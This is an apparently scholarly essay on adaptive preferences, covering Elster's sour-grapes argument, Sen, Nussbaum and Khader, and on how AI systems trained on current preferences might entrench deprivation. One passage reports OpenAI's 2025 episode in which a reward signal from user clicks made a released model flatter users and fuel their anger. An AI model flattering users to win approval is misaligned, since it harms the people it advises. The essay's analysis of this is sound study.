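# Adaptive preferences and the present state of affairs as a baseline for AI benefit

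## How an AI system's benefit is measured against current wants and circumstances

An adaptive preference is one that a person has because it fits the options that seem open to them. Someone who has never had a chance of schooling or paid work may stop wanting them, or never start. The political theorist Jon Elster, the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum argued that such preferences are a problem for any theory that judges a society by how far its members get what they want. That kind of theory would rate a society well if its members had learned to want little.

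The same measure appears in AI, where developers train many systems on what people choose, rate and ask for. In a well-known definition, the computer scientist Stuart Russell called machines beneficial to the extent that we can expect their actions to achieve "our objectives" (slides on the Future of Life Institute website, 2019). In Russell's design, a robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible. The robot starts out uncertain what those preferences are and learns about them from human behaviour. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, objected that people's behaviour may reflect the injustice they have lived with, so a system that follows their behaviour will act on that injustice too. How far the objection holds depends on what one means by a preference, what one compares an outcome with, and how preferences get into AI systems.

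### Preferences and welfare

A preference is a comparison that somebody makes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) writes it as "Agent A prefers X to Y" and distinguishes it from the impersonal claim that X is better than Y. The dispute about adaptive preferences is about how far a person's preferring X to Y shows that X is better.

One can learn what people prefer by asking them, which yields stated preferences, or by watching what they choose, which yields revealed preferences. Under the simplest formal rule for revealed preferences, X counts as at least as good as Y for a person if the person picks X from some set of options that also contains Y. If Y was never in the set, picking X doesn't show how the person ranks the two. Asking avoids this problem because people can state preferences between things they have no power to choose between (the Encyclopedia's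 examples include winning a particular lottery prize). But someone who has never had an option must answer from imagination or hearsay.

An informed preference is what a person would prefer if rational and fully informed. Philosophers differ on how demanding these conditions should be. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, reserves "ideal" for the preferences of someone with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities, and uses "informed" for preferences based on accurate information and considered judgement. Either way, someone has to work out what the preference would be, because the person may not have it yet.

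The preference-satisfaction view of welfare holds that a person is better off exactly to the extent that their preferences are satisfied. A preference is satisfied when the thing preferred comes about, whether or not the person feels satisfied. The main rivals are mental-state theories, which hold that welfare consists in states such as happiness, and "objective list" theories, which hold that things like health, education and friendship are good for people even if they don't want them.

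Few philosophers hold that satisfying just any preference makes a person better off. People want things because of false beliefs or the way someone framed the choice, and Fumagalli includes adaptation among the cases critics raise. The usual response is to count only informed and consistent preferences. Fumagalli defends this version and points out that it doesn't require a preference to have formed through any particular psychological process. That is sensible for most purposes, but it means that a preference someone has adapted to a bad situation can still count, as long as it is consistent and the person has the facts straight.

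A weaker way to rely on preferences is to treat them as evidence of welfare rather than as what welfare consists in. On this view, preferences are a good guide if people are trying to benefit themselves and are good judges of what benefits them. Adaptation is then an ordinary measurement problem, because people's circumstances can bias the evidence. If welfare is preference satisfaction itself, there is no such error, so critics have to challenge the theory.

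### Two baselines

People who complain that a system "takes the status quo as its baseline" may mean either of two baselines. The evaluative baseline is the ranking used to judge outcomes better or worse, such as a person's current preferences. The starting-point baseline is the situation from which one counts gains and losses, such as the person's present circumstances. It is easy to change one without changing the other.

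An invented case shows the difference between the two. Asha sews garments at home for a contractor who pays her per finished item. A training course in her town long excluded women but has just opened to them. The scores below show how she rates the two options now and how she would have rated them if the course had always been open to her.

| | Piecework | Course |
|---|---|---|
| Asha's present wants | 6 | 4 |
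| Her wants had the course always been open | 4 | 8 |

An AI adviser that scores the options by her present wants recommends piecework, 6 to 4. If it scores them by the bottom row, it recommends the course, 8 to 4. The course, the pay and the town are the same in both calculations, so the change in recommendation comes entirely from the evaluative baseline.

Each recommendation uses only the order of the numbers within one row. The table has no common scale for Asha as she is and Asha as she would have been, so it doesn't establish that she would be better off with the 8 than she is with the 6. In real life, nobody can observe the bottom row.

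The starting point doesn't change which option a system chooses if it just picks the highest score. Asha currently does piecework, so on her present scores, moving to the course is a loss of 2. If we count instead from a world in which she had already taken the course, piecework is a gain of 2. Piecework still comes out on top, because changing the starting point shifts every option's score by the same amount.

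The status quo starts to matter when benefit is measured as improvement. Suppose an app finds Asha better-paid sewing orders. She is then better off than she is today, plausibly by either row of the table, since both favor more money for the same work. A developer who asks only "is she better off than before?" will record a success without comparing the app to the course. So replacing Asha's present wants with better ones would not, on its own, remove the status quo from the calculation.

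The case also shows that choices reveal preferences only among the options in a person's feasible set, meaning those she can in fact choose. The course was outside Asha's feasible set while it excluded women, so strictly speaking, her years of sewing then reveal nothing about whether she prefers piecework to the course. Only her choices since the course opened to women do. A system that assumes people like best whatever they do most would wrongly count those earlier years as evidence that she prefers piecework, and it would be very confident because it has years of data.

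The table also doesn't show why the rows differ. Asha may know nobody who has taken the course, or she may have talked herself out of wanting it. Or she may have built up skills, customers and a daily routine around sewing, in which case the 6 might be a sound judgement about the life she now has.

### How preferences enter AI systems

Chatbot developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which the workshop paper *Position* (2026) still describes as the dominant technique for shaping a model's behaviour by preferences. People rate a model's answers or pick the better of two. The developer uses those judgements to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then trains the chatbot to produce answers that score highly.

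To get from judgements to scores, the developer needs an assumption about how people choose. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give the most common one, called Boltzmann rationality:

$$P(c) \propto \exp(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U(c)])$$

The probability that a person makes choice *c* rises exponentially with its expected utility *U*. The parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At zero they choose at random, and as β grows they approach a perfect maximiser. With β at 1 and Asha's present scores, she would pick piecework over the course about 88% of the time. Training does the reverse and estimates utilities from choices. If a person picks piecework 88 times in 100, the estimated utility of piecework is 2 higher than that of the course, whether the person loves sewing or has given up on everything else.

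As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, however, raters mostly answer narrow questions, such as how well a response follows the instructions. A reward model trained on their answers is therefore not a record of people's life choices. Raters don't tell developers that Asha should stay at home and sew, so if adaptive preferences enter the model through ratings, they do so indirectly, through what raters regard as sensible advice for someone like her.

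Inference from behaviour is more direct. In inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm observes what someone does and looks for a reward function that would make those actions optimal. Recommender systems often use a cruder version of this, assuming that people engage most with the items they find most rewarding. As Gabriel also notes, many different reward functions fit the same behaviour, so choosing among them requires assumptions about how rational people are. Russell's uncertain robot tries to account for this. But its uncertainty is about what Asha prefers. It could remove all of that uncertainty, arrive at exactly 6 and 4, and still recommend piecework.

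The third route is personalisation, which fits a system to one user. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) divides the methods into prompting, retrieval of stored material about the user, and training on the user's own preferences, sometimes with a personal reward model learned from past interactions. Training on one user's preferences needs a lot of data from that person and risks overfitting to their habits. According to *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all have some form of memory that lasts across sessions. This route matters most for Asha, because an assistant that remembers two years of her questions about thread and delivery dates has a detailed picture of the life she led while the course was shut.

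Actual systems are not scored by current wants alone. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a mix of reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. How these signals are weighted affects how the model behaves. In April 2025 the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. The small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. OpenAI released it, found that it validated people's doubts and fuelled their anger, and began withdrawing it within days. The episode had nothing to do with deprivation, but it is a clear case of users approving of a model that was worse for them.

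Anthropic's published target for its models is even more mixed. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) ask the model to attend to a user's immediate desires, final goals, right to make decisions about their own life, and long-term flourishing, without being paternalistic. They accept forms of reliance on the model that a person "would endorse on reflection". These aims could conflict in Asha's case, because respect for her decisions favours helping with the sewing she asked about, while concern for her flourishing might favour mentioning the course.

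### Gabriel's six targets and the claim about discrimination

Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, set out six things that a developer might align a system with, and found a difficulty in each.

1. **Instructions.** The system does what the person tells it to do. King Midas got what he asked for, and it ruined him.
2. **Expressed intentions.** The system does what the person means. People can mean to do something foolish or harmful.
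3. **Revealed preferences.** The system does what the person's behaviour shows they prefer.
4. **Informed preferences.** The system does what the person would want if rational and informed. The developer must now apply a corrective filter to the wants it observes, and full information is compatible with harmful ends.
5. **Interest or well-being.** The system does what is objectively best for the person. This leaves open how to trade one person's interests against another's, or against their rights.
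6. **Values.** The system does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it. Somebody then has to pick the values.

The first three targets all take Asha's present wants and circumstances as given. Informed preferences might help her, depending on whether facts about the course would change her mind. Well-being adds a standard that doesn't depend on her current wants. Values may or may not provide such a standard, since the society that defines them could be the one that kept women off the course. Gabriel proposes looking for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could all endorse.

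Gabriel makes three objections to relying on revealed preferences. People want things that harm them, for instance through ignorance or addiction. They also have preferences about how others should live, some of them malicious. Finally, preferences adapt to circumstances. Gabriel quotes Sen's *On Ethics and Economics*, which says that a person who has had a life of misfortune and little hope may be more easily reconciled to deprivation than someone raised in comfort. Gabriel writes that such people may want less because they have adjusted to their situation and mistakenly believe it is all they are entitled to hope for. An AI system that responds to their preferences could therefore act on data that is "heavily compromised and reflects entrenched discrimination".

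That passage describes both a false belief about what a person is entitled to, which information might correct, and a change in the want itself, which could persist however much information the person has. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues place adaptation to an oppressive environment in the second category. The new preferences are no more informed or rational than the old ones, so there is no better-informed self for the system to defer to. They add that optimising for current preferences also risks shifting those preferences in undesirable ways.

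More recent work agrees that current preferences can't be the whole standard. *Justice After Identity* (2026) treats them as evidence relevant to alignment but not as its final measure, and *Constructive Alignment* (2026) warns that a snapshot of them may misrepresent a person's longer-term commitments. This agreement is about principle, however, and Gabriel's sentence about discrimination is partly a prediction. The claim to test is that an AI system may help keep unjust arrangements in place if it counts as beneficial whatever satisfies people's current wants or improves on their current position.

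For that to be true, four conditions must hold. First, deprivation must lead people to want less, enough to change what they choose or say. Second, their adjusted wants must be a poor guide to what is good for them or owed to them, which is a question for moral argument rather than data. Third, those wants must reach the system and change what it does. Fourth, the system's advice must make the arrangement last longer. This might happen if the system told Asha and all her neighbours that piecework suited them best, so that no women took the course and it continued to seem meant for men. Gabriel supports the first condition with the quotation from Sen, but offers no measurements for the others.

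## Elster's argument about wants that adjust to what is possible

In the 1982 essay *Sour grapes*, Elster asked why a society should judge its arrangements by how far people get what they want, when those arrangements may have shaped the wants. The title comes from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. A slightly different version of the essay became the title chapter of Elster's 1983 book *Sour Grapes*.

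The fox wants the grapes but can't get them, so he comes to think they are sour and stops wanting them. Suppose somebody has to decide whether to keep him away from the grapes, and does so by counting how many wants each option satisfies. Keeping him away leaves none of his wants unsatisfied, because he no longer wants the grapes. But he stopped wanting them only because he was convinced he would never have them, so it is hard to see how his not wanting them could justify keeping him away.

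Elster criticizes utilitarianism, which in the versions he discusses ranks social arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. He thinks that the adjustment of wants to what is possible is also a problem for any other theory that relies on wants at some point. John Rawls's theory of justice, for example, compares people's shares of "primary goods", such as income and liberties, rather than their satisfaction. But to compare a bundle with more income to one with more of something else, Rawls still has to ask which one people prefer.

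The fable of the fox and the grapes doesn't quite fit Elster's argument, as the philosopher Richard Holton points out in a preface to the 2016 edition of Elster's book. The fox wrongly believes the grapes are sour, and tasting one would correct him. To illustrate Elster's argument, the fox would have to know that the grapes are sweet and have stopped wanting them anyway.

### How the adjustment works

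Wanting many things you can't have is hard to live with. Elster proposes that people often escape this tension without deciding to, because their wants for things out of reach fade. He describes this as a causal process that takes place "behind my back", regulated by something like a drive. The idea draws on the psychologist Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people shift their attitudes to reduce the discomfort of holding ones that clash. Most of Elster's other support comes from history, especially Paul Veyne's study of authority in classical antiquity. Other researchers ran the laboratory tests.

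Nobody steers adaptation, so it can easily go too far. Elster expects that it will, leaving people wanting less than they could get, partly because they adapt to the options they think they have. He suggests that where very few people rise in society, everyone else expects no chance of rising and lowers their wants to match. Asha's wants might still fit the years when the training course excluded women if she hasn't fully absorbed the news that it now admits them.

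Elster uses a missed promotion to distinguish adaptation from two similar responses. Someone who doesn't get the job may say that the bosses are afraid of talented people. That is wishful thinking, which distorts how the person sees the situation. Someone else may say that the top job isn't worth having, which is adaptation, because they now value the job less. Or they may deliberately build a life around the free time that the lesser job allows, which is character planning.

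A person who plans their character acts on a second-order desire, meaning a desire about which desires to have. Stoics and Buddhists recommend this, and Elster has no objection to it. He thinks adaptation tends to make people think less of the things they can't have, while character planning tends to make them think more of the things they can. But these are only tendencies, so he thinks one generally has to look at how the want formed. In the 1983 preface, he admits that he had been too enthusiastic in earlier work about people's power to choose their own character.

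Learning is harder to tell apart from adaptation. Elster discusses Sen's example of a farm labourer who is reluctant to move to the city but might come to like it there. If he does, he may have learned something about city life or resigned himself to it. To tell which, Elster suggests imagining that he is sent back. He will still prefer the city if he learned something, but will go back to preferring the countryside if he merely adapted.

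A utilitarian can account for learning by giving more weight to the preferences of people who have tried both ways of life. Everyone could even be made to try both, although Elster worries that people raised in the countryside every second year, though better informed, would have "less substance as persons". Adaptation is a much worse problem because if the labourer will prefer whichever place he is put in, his preferences can't settle where he should live.

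Elster also distinguishes adaptation from precommitment, where someone deliberately gives up options. Some people marry partly to make it harder to leave each other on a whim. They wanted to stay together before they restricted their options, so it isn't suspicious that the want and the restriction match. It can become suspicious later, if the couple want to stay together only because leaving has become so hard.

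Elster's last contrast is between adaptation and manipulation. The political theorist Steven Lukes had written that the supreme exercise of power is to get others to have the desires you want them to have. Elster agrees that rulers benefit when their subjects want little, but denies that this explains why the subjects want little. He thinks they adapt because constant frustration would be unbearable. Following Veyne, he even doubts that rulers can produce such wants on purpose. A study of the ancient world is weak support for that doubt, since Lukes was thinking partly of the mass media. But Elster doesn't need the doubt to make his positive point that an unjust arrangement can make people content with it without anybody planning this.

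### Elster's tests

Outsiders can rarely watch a want form, so Elster looks for signs they could check. One sign, from the labourer's case, is whether the preference reverses when the person's situation does. Elster treats this only as a rough guide, because addictions are also hard to reverse, though nobody would call them learning, and people can lose what they have learned.

Another test is freedom to do otherwise. If a person wants to do something, is free to do it or not, and knows this, Elster concludes that necessity can't have shaped the want, though it might still have some other disreputable origin. For people who lack that freedom, he offers a weaker sign. Someone who wants plenty of things they can't have is evidently not in the habit of adjusting their wants to what they can get, so we have some reason to trust their other wants. He is suspicious when the best thing a person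 can get is also the best thing they can imagine. That seems somewhat unfair to people who are content because their lives are good.

Asha's case shows a gap in these tests. Suppose she knows the course has opened, has thought about it for a year, and still prefers sewing. She is free to sew and free not to, so she passes the freedom test. Her preference also didn't change when her options did, which makes it look less like adaptation. Yet she has her sewing skills, customers and routine because for years she had no alternative. A lasting effect of exclusion can therefore pass both tests more easily than a temporary one.

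The philosopher and economist Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, identifies a confusion that helps to explain this. Elster confuses wants that depend on what a person is able to do with wants that depend on the person's situation. One of Elster's examples is a man who prefers London when he lives in Paris and Paris when he lives in London. This man can move whenever he likes, so his options are the same in both cities and only his location changes. Elster anticipates this objection and calls the distinction merely conceptual. The distinction is real in Asha's case, because the course has become available to her while her daily life has stayed the same.

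Elster recognizes that present freedom may not be enough. He recalls Aristotle's view that to blame someone for an action, we may need to know whether they had a choice earlier, and he ends the essay by concluding that "ethics needs history". This conclusion is hard to apply with only a record of current preferences. Elster suggests that we might identify people who tend to adapt by checking whether their preferences vary systematically with their options. He expects the correlation to be crude, since the same person may adapt at one time and not at another.

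The most formal of the tests is also the most tentative. Let $P_1$ be a person's strict preferences under one feasible set and $P_2$ their strict preferences under another. Elster proposes that if the preferences are autonomous, there should be no two options *x* and *y* for which

$$x\,P_1\,y \quad\text{and}\quad y\,P_2\,x$$

For Elster, preferences may give way to indifference when options disappear, and new ones may form when options appear, but they shouldn't reverse. In his example, a free civilian would rather be free than be a prisoner in a concentration camp, and would rather be a prisoner than a guard. Once inside the camp, the same person might come to prefer being a guard to being free, and rank being a prisoner last. If the person instead became indifferent between being free and being a prisoner, but still preferred both to being a guard, Elster would see this as "a truly Stoic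 mastery of self".

Taken literally, this test rules out too much. Someone who expects to hate something, tries it and loves it has also reversed a strict preference, and Elster thinks social choice should rely on preferences formed this way.

### The Industrial Revolution and the two conclusions

Elster's main example is the old dispute over whether the Industrial Revolution made British people better or worse off between 1750 and 1850. Historians look at wages, employment, sickness and death rates. Elster asks what follows if people's wants changed too. He compares pre-industrial life, industrial life as it turned out, and a possible industrial society with greater or more widely shared benefits. The scores below are invented but satisfy his assumptions. They represent the total satisfaction of everyone's wants and, unlike Asha's scores, can be compared across rows.

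| | Pre-industrial life | Industrial life | More prosperous industrial life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-industrial wants | 10 | 6 | 7 |
| Industrial wants | 2 | 5 | 9 |

Before industrialisation, people have what they consider the best of the three. Afterwards they wouldn't go back, since that would take them from 5 to 2, but they are frustrated because they can now picture something much better. Their satisfaction is only 5, while their ancestors' was 10. There is evidence that better chances can go with more frustration. Elster cites *The American Soldier*, a 1949 study that found more frustration over promotion in the branches of the services where promotion was more likely.

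An ordinal utilitarian, who uses only the order of the options within each row, gets no answer, because the old way of life ranks above the new in the top row and below it in the bottom row. A cardinal utilitarian, who can add up and compare the scores, concludes that industrialisation was a mistake, because 10 is more than 5. Elster finds this unacceptable. In his view, people gained autonomy when they stopped fitting their wants to a narrow life. He argues that a large enough gain in autonomy must sometimes outweigh a loss of satisfaction, because otherwise a government could solve social problems by handing out tranquillisers.

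Elster admits a gap in his argument. The frustration might have come from unrealistic expectations rather than new wants, and a utilitarian could reasonably disregard unhappiness that rests on irrational beliefs. He offers replies but says he isn't fully confident in them.

Mongin adds that the example conflicts with Elster's own criteria. Industrial workers want more than they have, which Elster treats as a sign of autonomy, but they have also reversed their strict ranking of the old life and the new, which fails his formal test. Elster could answer that each test is only evidence, and that this one is mainly meant to identify the rare people who plan their characters. Mongin's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the top row requires scores from pre-industrial people for an industrial society they have never seen. Ordinary utilitarianism needs only the 10 and the 5, the scores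 people give to the lives they actually lead.

Holton's preface draws two conclusions from this, and they need different premises. The first is about indeterminacy. If people's wants adapt without limit, whatever we do will satisfy them, so a theory on which we should satisfy wants can't guide our choices. The second is about injustice. Even when an adapted want can be satisfied, satisfying it isn't good enough, as with the fox, who would have been better off with the grapes.

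Indeterminacy in Holton's form needs no moral premise about autonomy. It does need an extreme factual one. Suppose satisfaction is the amount people get minus the amount they have come to expect, and that their expectations rise to a fraction *k* of what they get. Someone who gets an amount *g* then has satisfaction of

$$g - kg = (1-k)\,g$$

If one policy gives everyone 10 and another gives everyone 100, the satisfaction scores are 10 and 100 when people don't adapt at all. When people adapt by nine-tenths, the scores are 1 and 10, which are closer together but in the same order. The policies tie only when adaptation is complete (*k* = 1). So in this simple model, the second policy is still better by the theory's standard even when adaptation is very strong.

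Elster's own version of indeterminacy has weaker conditions. People's rankings must flip when their circumstances change, and satisfaction must be incomparable between the two sets of circumstances, but adaptation need not be complete. An AI adviser could avoid the deadlock by always using people's current wants. In the table, it would tell pre-industrial people to stay as they are and industrial people to continue towards greater prosperity. Both answers are definite, but the adviser's verdict on industrial life would depend on whether people ask before or after industrialization.

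The conclusion that an arrangement is unjust can hold even if only one person has adapted to it, and only partly. It relies on the moral premise that a want can't justify the arrangement that produced it. This premise is plausible, but it only rules out one justification for keeping the fox from the grapes and doesn't show that anyone wronged him. Perhaps the grapes belonged to someone else, or there were too few for everyone. In the fable, the only obstacle is that the vine is high. To conclude that the arrangement is unjust, Elster also needs to explain what makes it so.

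### Whether the fault is lost autonomy

Elster argues that adapted wants aren't autonomous, meaning roughly that they aren't the person's own. He admits that he can't define autonomy. He can list many processes that make wants non-autonomous, but he won't say that a want produced by none of them is autonomous. He also doesn't explain very well why it should matter that a process is causal and unnoticed. Most people like the food they grew up with, and they never chose to. If every want that formed without the person noticing were defective, most wants would be. Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* goes further and argues that many supposed cases of sour grapes are fully rational preferences.

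In *Sour Grapes and Character Planning*, Luc Bovens (1992) locates the fault in the preferences that people end up with, arguing that character planning leaves a person with a coherent set of preferences and sour grapes does not. The fox turns against these particular grapes without changing his mind about what makes grapes worth eating. In the same way, Asha might dismiss this course while still believing that training and better pay are worth having. A person who plans their character also revises their reasons, so their preferences and reasons fit together again.

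Bovens's proposal is attractive because an outsider could check it by asking someone about their reasons as well as their choices. But it would miss the most thorough adaptation. If Asha had grown up with no sense that training was worth having for a woman, her dismissal of the course would fit the rest of her views. The philosopher David Zimmerman objected that Bovens overlooks important kinds of adaptation by concentrating on the content of preferences. Colburn (2011) sets the proposal aside for the same reason in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*.

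Colburn agrees with Elster that adaptation undermines autonomy and tries to supply the missing explanation of why. An autonomous person decides for herself what to value. Adaptation interferes with this because it is a covert influence, meaning one that works only while the person is unaware of its true explanation. Colburn draws on Roger Crisp's criticism of persuasive advertising, which can tie a product to an unconscious desire through a link the consumer would reject after a moment's thought.

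This handles the food example well. I can know that I like a dish because my parents cooked it, and go on liking it, but the fox can't sensibly think "I don't want the grapes because I can't reach them, and that shows they aren't worth having". Colburn's account also suggests telling people how their want came about to check whether it survives. If Asha stopped disliking the course when she realised that she had only been protecting herself from disappointment, covert influence would be a good explanation of her dislike.

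But some people know why they want little. Imagine that Asha's neighbour Meena wanted to take the course, knew that it excluded women, and got tired of being miserable about it. She set out to stop wanting it by finding other things to care about, and after some months she succeeded. Elster calls this character planning. If she revised her reasons along the way, her preferences are coherent, so Bovens would not object to them. Colburn's account doesn't apply either, because nothing was hidden from her. A system that counts satisfied wants will now register no harm to Meena from the exclusion, as it did with the fox.

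Zimmerman raised this kind of case against Elster, calling it self-abnegation: someone with drastically reduced options consciously gets rid of the desires that are making them unhappy. Colburn doesn't have to call such a person autonomous, because he claims only that freedom from covert influence is necessary for deciding things for oneself, and leaves open whether it is sufficient. He also allows that something may still be wrong with the person's situation. That is a reasonable position, but it means that hidden influence can't be the only problem with relying on people's adjusted wants.

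Meena's case suggests that the circularity in the fox argument matters more than the loss of autonomy. Although she knowingly decided to give up the want, the exclusion caused her to do so, and it still seems wrong to defend the exclusion by pointing out that she no longer minds. But people also give up wanting things they have no claim to, such as a neighbour's house, and we don't think anything has gone wrong there. Telling the two cases apart requires a view about what Meena should have been able to do, which psychology can't provide. Serene Khader, a philosopher who works on deprivation in poor countries, includes such a view in her definition. She counts a preference as adaptive partly because it conflicts with the person's basic flourishing.

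## Case reports of deprivation in Sen, Nussbaum and Khader

Sen starts with people who are hungry, ill or overworked and who nevertheless seem content. We can see that something is wrong before we know anything about how their wants formed. The fox in the fable only misses some grapes, and nothing suggests that he has a bad life, so Elster has to find the fault in the way he stopped wanting them.

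### Sen on hope and small mercies

Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, describes someone who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but whom religion, propaganda or cultural pressure has made satisfied with his lot. Sen cannot believe that this person is doing well just because he is happy. He considers happiness only part of a good life.

Counting desires instead of happiness doesn't help much, because downtrodden people often "lack the courage to desire" what others desire with confidence. Sen attributes this to a lack of hope and a fear of disappointment. He also distinguishes desiring a thing from valuing it, since people can still value something they have learned to live without. In Elster's account, by contrast, adaptation makes people value the thing less. If Asha is as Sen describes, she might tell an AI adviser that she doesn't want to take the course but thinks training is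 worth having, so the adviser would learn more by asking both what she wants and what she values.

Sen is especially worried about comparisons between people. Suppose a health service can send a nurse to one of two villages (the numbers are invented). In the richer village, one person in ten is ill, and people rate their desire for a nurse at 8 out of 10. In the poorer village, four in ten are ill, but nobody there has ever had a nurse or expects one, and they rate their desire at 3. A service that decides by strength of desire will send the nurse to the richer village. The economist Lionel Robbins seems to have thought that nobody could compare different people's desires scientifically. Sen objects that such comparisons, even if possible, distort our picture of how well people are living.

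The poorer villagers would still rather have a nurse than not. A muted desire can distort comparisons between people without changing how any of them ranks their own options. An assistant that advises only Asha needs only her ranking, so adaptation would have to reverse that ranking to mislead it. A system that divides nurses or money among many people by how strongly they ask is much easier to mislead.

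Sen (1987) argues in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* that it makes sense for deprived people, given what they believe about their prospects, to take pleasure in small mercies and trim their desires, because this spares them frustration. He writes that any embarrassment belongs to the utilitarian who measures their welfare by happiness or desire. Sen therefore doesn't need a theory of autonomy. Meena, who knowingly talked herself out of wanting the course, was a difficult case for Elster, but Sen can say that her adjustment was sensible and that her contentment is still a bad measure of what she lost.

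Sen instead looks at functionings, the things people do or are, such as being well nourished or being able to appear in public without shame. A capability is the real freedom to achieve a functioning. Sen considers possessions too indirect a measure, because someone with a parasitic disease may eat more than a poorer neighbour and still be more undernourished.

Sen uses this standard to answer scholars who doubted that the idea of personal welfare applied in some traditional societies. They had observed that a typical rural Indian woman would find a question about her own welfare unintelligible or answer it by describing her family's. Sen replies that undernourishment is bad for her whether or not she thinks in those terms. He adds that her attitude helps sustain the unequal division of food and medical care, because unequal arrangements often survive by gaining the support of the people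 they deprive. This is relevant to whether adapted wants make an unjust arrangement last longer. But the mechanism requires only the women's own acceptance, so it doesn't show how much an AI system would add by repeating their wants back to them.

### Jayamma, Vasanti and the women of Andhra Pradesh

Sen mostly describes types of deprived people, such as the "hopeless destitute" and the "tamed housewife". Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), describes particular women she met in India.

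Vasanti, a woman from Ahmedabad, stayed for years with a husband who gambled, drank and beat her. He had a vasectomy to collect a government cash payment, which left her without children who might have supported her. Nussbaum writes that Vasanti thought the abuse was painful and bad, but part of women's lot. She went back to her own family and earned a little by sewing in her brothers' shop. The Self-Employed Women's Association (SEWA), a union and bank for poor working women, later helped her get a loan so that she no longer depended on her brothers. By the time Nussbaum met her, she was helping other women report violence to the police and had come to see abuse as a violation of their rights.

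Jayamma carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for about forty-five years. She carried 500 to 700 a day on her head, twenty at a time, and never earned more than five rupees a day. Men did this work for a while and then moved on to moulding bricks or loading the kiln, lighter work that paid up to twice as much. Employers never let women learn those jobs. At home, Jayamma did all the housework and supported the children while her husband spent his wages on himself. According to Nussbaum, she neither protested nor thought any of this wrong. She changed less than Vasanti, although she learned to make demands on the government and the health service.

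The third case concerns severely malnourished women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government consciousness-raising programme, they apparently didn't think of themselves as malnourished or their surroundings as unhealthy. Afterwards they pressed local officials for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. Their discontent rose sharply, so a developer who judged the programme by a satisfaction survey might have called it a failure. But Nussbaum reports that the women were happy with the improvements and wouldn't choose to go back.

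Nussbaum infers that people escape this kind of adaptation in two stages. They come to see their situation as bad, and they come to see themselves as having a right to something better. Jayamma and the Andhra Pradesh women had to go through both stages, while Vasanti needed only the second.

The evidence for these readings is uneven. Vasanti hated the violence all along and left before she had the SEWA loan, so her years in the marriage may reflect her options more than her wants. Jayamma's case is harder to interpret because Nussbaum describes her in two ways. In the chapter on adaptive preferences, Jayamma doesn't think the division of labour at the kiln is bad. In the book's introduction, *Feminism and International Development*, she "feels she has a bad deal" but sees no way of changing it. She also refused to work as a domestic servant because, she said, a servant is allied with a class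 that is her enemy, so she seems not to have accepted the social order.

Even a perfectly clear case couldn't show how common adaptation is. It could refute a general claim, such as that people who don't complain have nothing to complain about. But Nussbaum writes that she is not an empirical social scientist and that the book is not a record of sustained empirical research. She interviewed Vasanti at SEWA's offices, where she was likely to meet women whose expectations had risen. She met the Andhra Pradesh women after the programme, so her account of their earlier attitudes must rely on recollection. She doesn't compare them with similar women whom no programme reached. Silence is also ambiguous because, as Nussbaum notes, oppressed women often say different things to people they trust.

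Researchers need surveys, such as one of widows' health that Sen cites, to find out how common adaptation is. Ingrid Robeyns concludes in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* that adaptation is real. But she quotes David Clark, who judged in 2009 that the evidence available in development studies gave the adaptation argument only limited support.

### Why Nussbaum judges preferences by a list

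Nussbaum thinks that Elster's definition is too broad. Children who want to fly like birds drop the wish when they find that they can't, and are probably better off for it. Nussbaum once wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, and many short people have given up on professional basketball. All of them adjusted their desires to what was possible without planning to, as the fox did, and nobody should try to revive their hopes. Jayamma's acceptance is different because she had a right to fair pay, whereas nobody has a right to be an opera star. Nussbaum concludes that we need an account of what people are entitled to, as Meena's case also suggested.

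Nussbaum argues that improving the way preferences form, with more information or more careful reflection, still requires a judgement about what is good. Her example is SEWA, whose members make videos of poor women doing new things, such as working in health care. Women who watch them gain confidence and start to want more. But videos can also teach women that they belong at home or deserve abuse. We call the SEWA videos an improvement because we already think that self-respect and economic independence are good. Any method that reliably favours SEWA's videos must therefore include some values, and Nussbaum would rather state those values openly.

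Nussbaum lists central capabilities, including bodily integrity, literacy, political liberties and property rights on equal terms with men. Each has a threshold, a minimum level that governments owe to everyone. She argues that when a society chooses its basic political principles, it should disregard a habitual preference to go without something on the list, but count an equally habitual preference to have it. She defends this deliberate double standard by appeal to the kind of life that is worthy of human dignity, so how a preference formed doesn't settle whether it counts.

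Nussbaum's list of capabilities protects what people can do and leaves them free not to do it. She tells of Hamida Khala, a traditional Muslim woman in Pakistan who gave up veiling, regretted it, and in some respects wished to return to it. But Khala vehemently opposed compulsory veiling when a political lobby asked her to support it. Nussbaum sees nothing wrong with wanting to wear a veil, but she thinks a law forcing all women to wear one would take away a capability.

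People's desires still play a part in justifying the list. Nussbaum gave little weight to property rights until she found how much women in India cared about owning land. She also argues that women who have gained literacy, health or political liberties don't want to give them up, which suggests that they have learned something rather than merely adapted again. But Elster treated irreversibility as only a rough guide, and gaining an opportunity doesn't always change what a person wants. *When Microcredit Doesn't Empower Poor Women* discusses women who still prefer to be subordinate to men after getting small loans, so we can't safely predict from Vasanti's story what other borrowers will come to want.

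### Khader's definition

Khader also brings in a standard of how well a life is going, but a thinner one than Nussbaum's. In the 2011 definition that Robeyns quotes on LibreTexts, a preference is adaptive if it meets three conditions:

1. It is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing.
2. The person formed it under conditions unfavourable to her basic flourishing.
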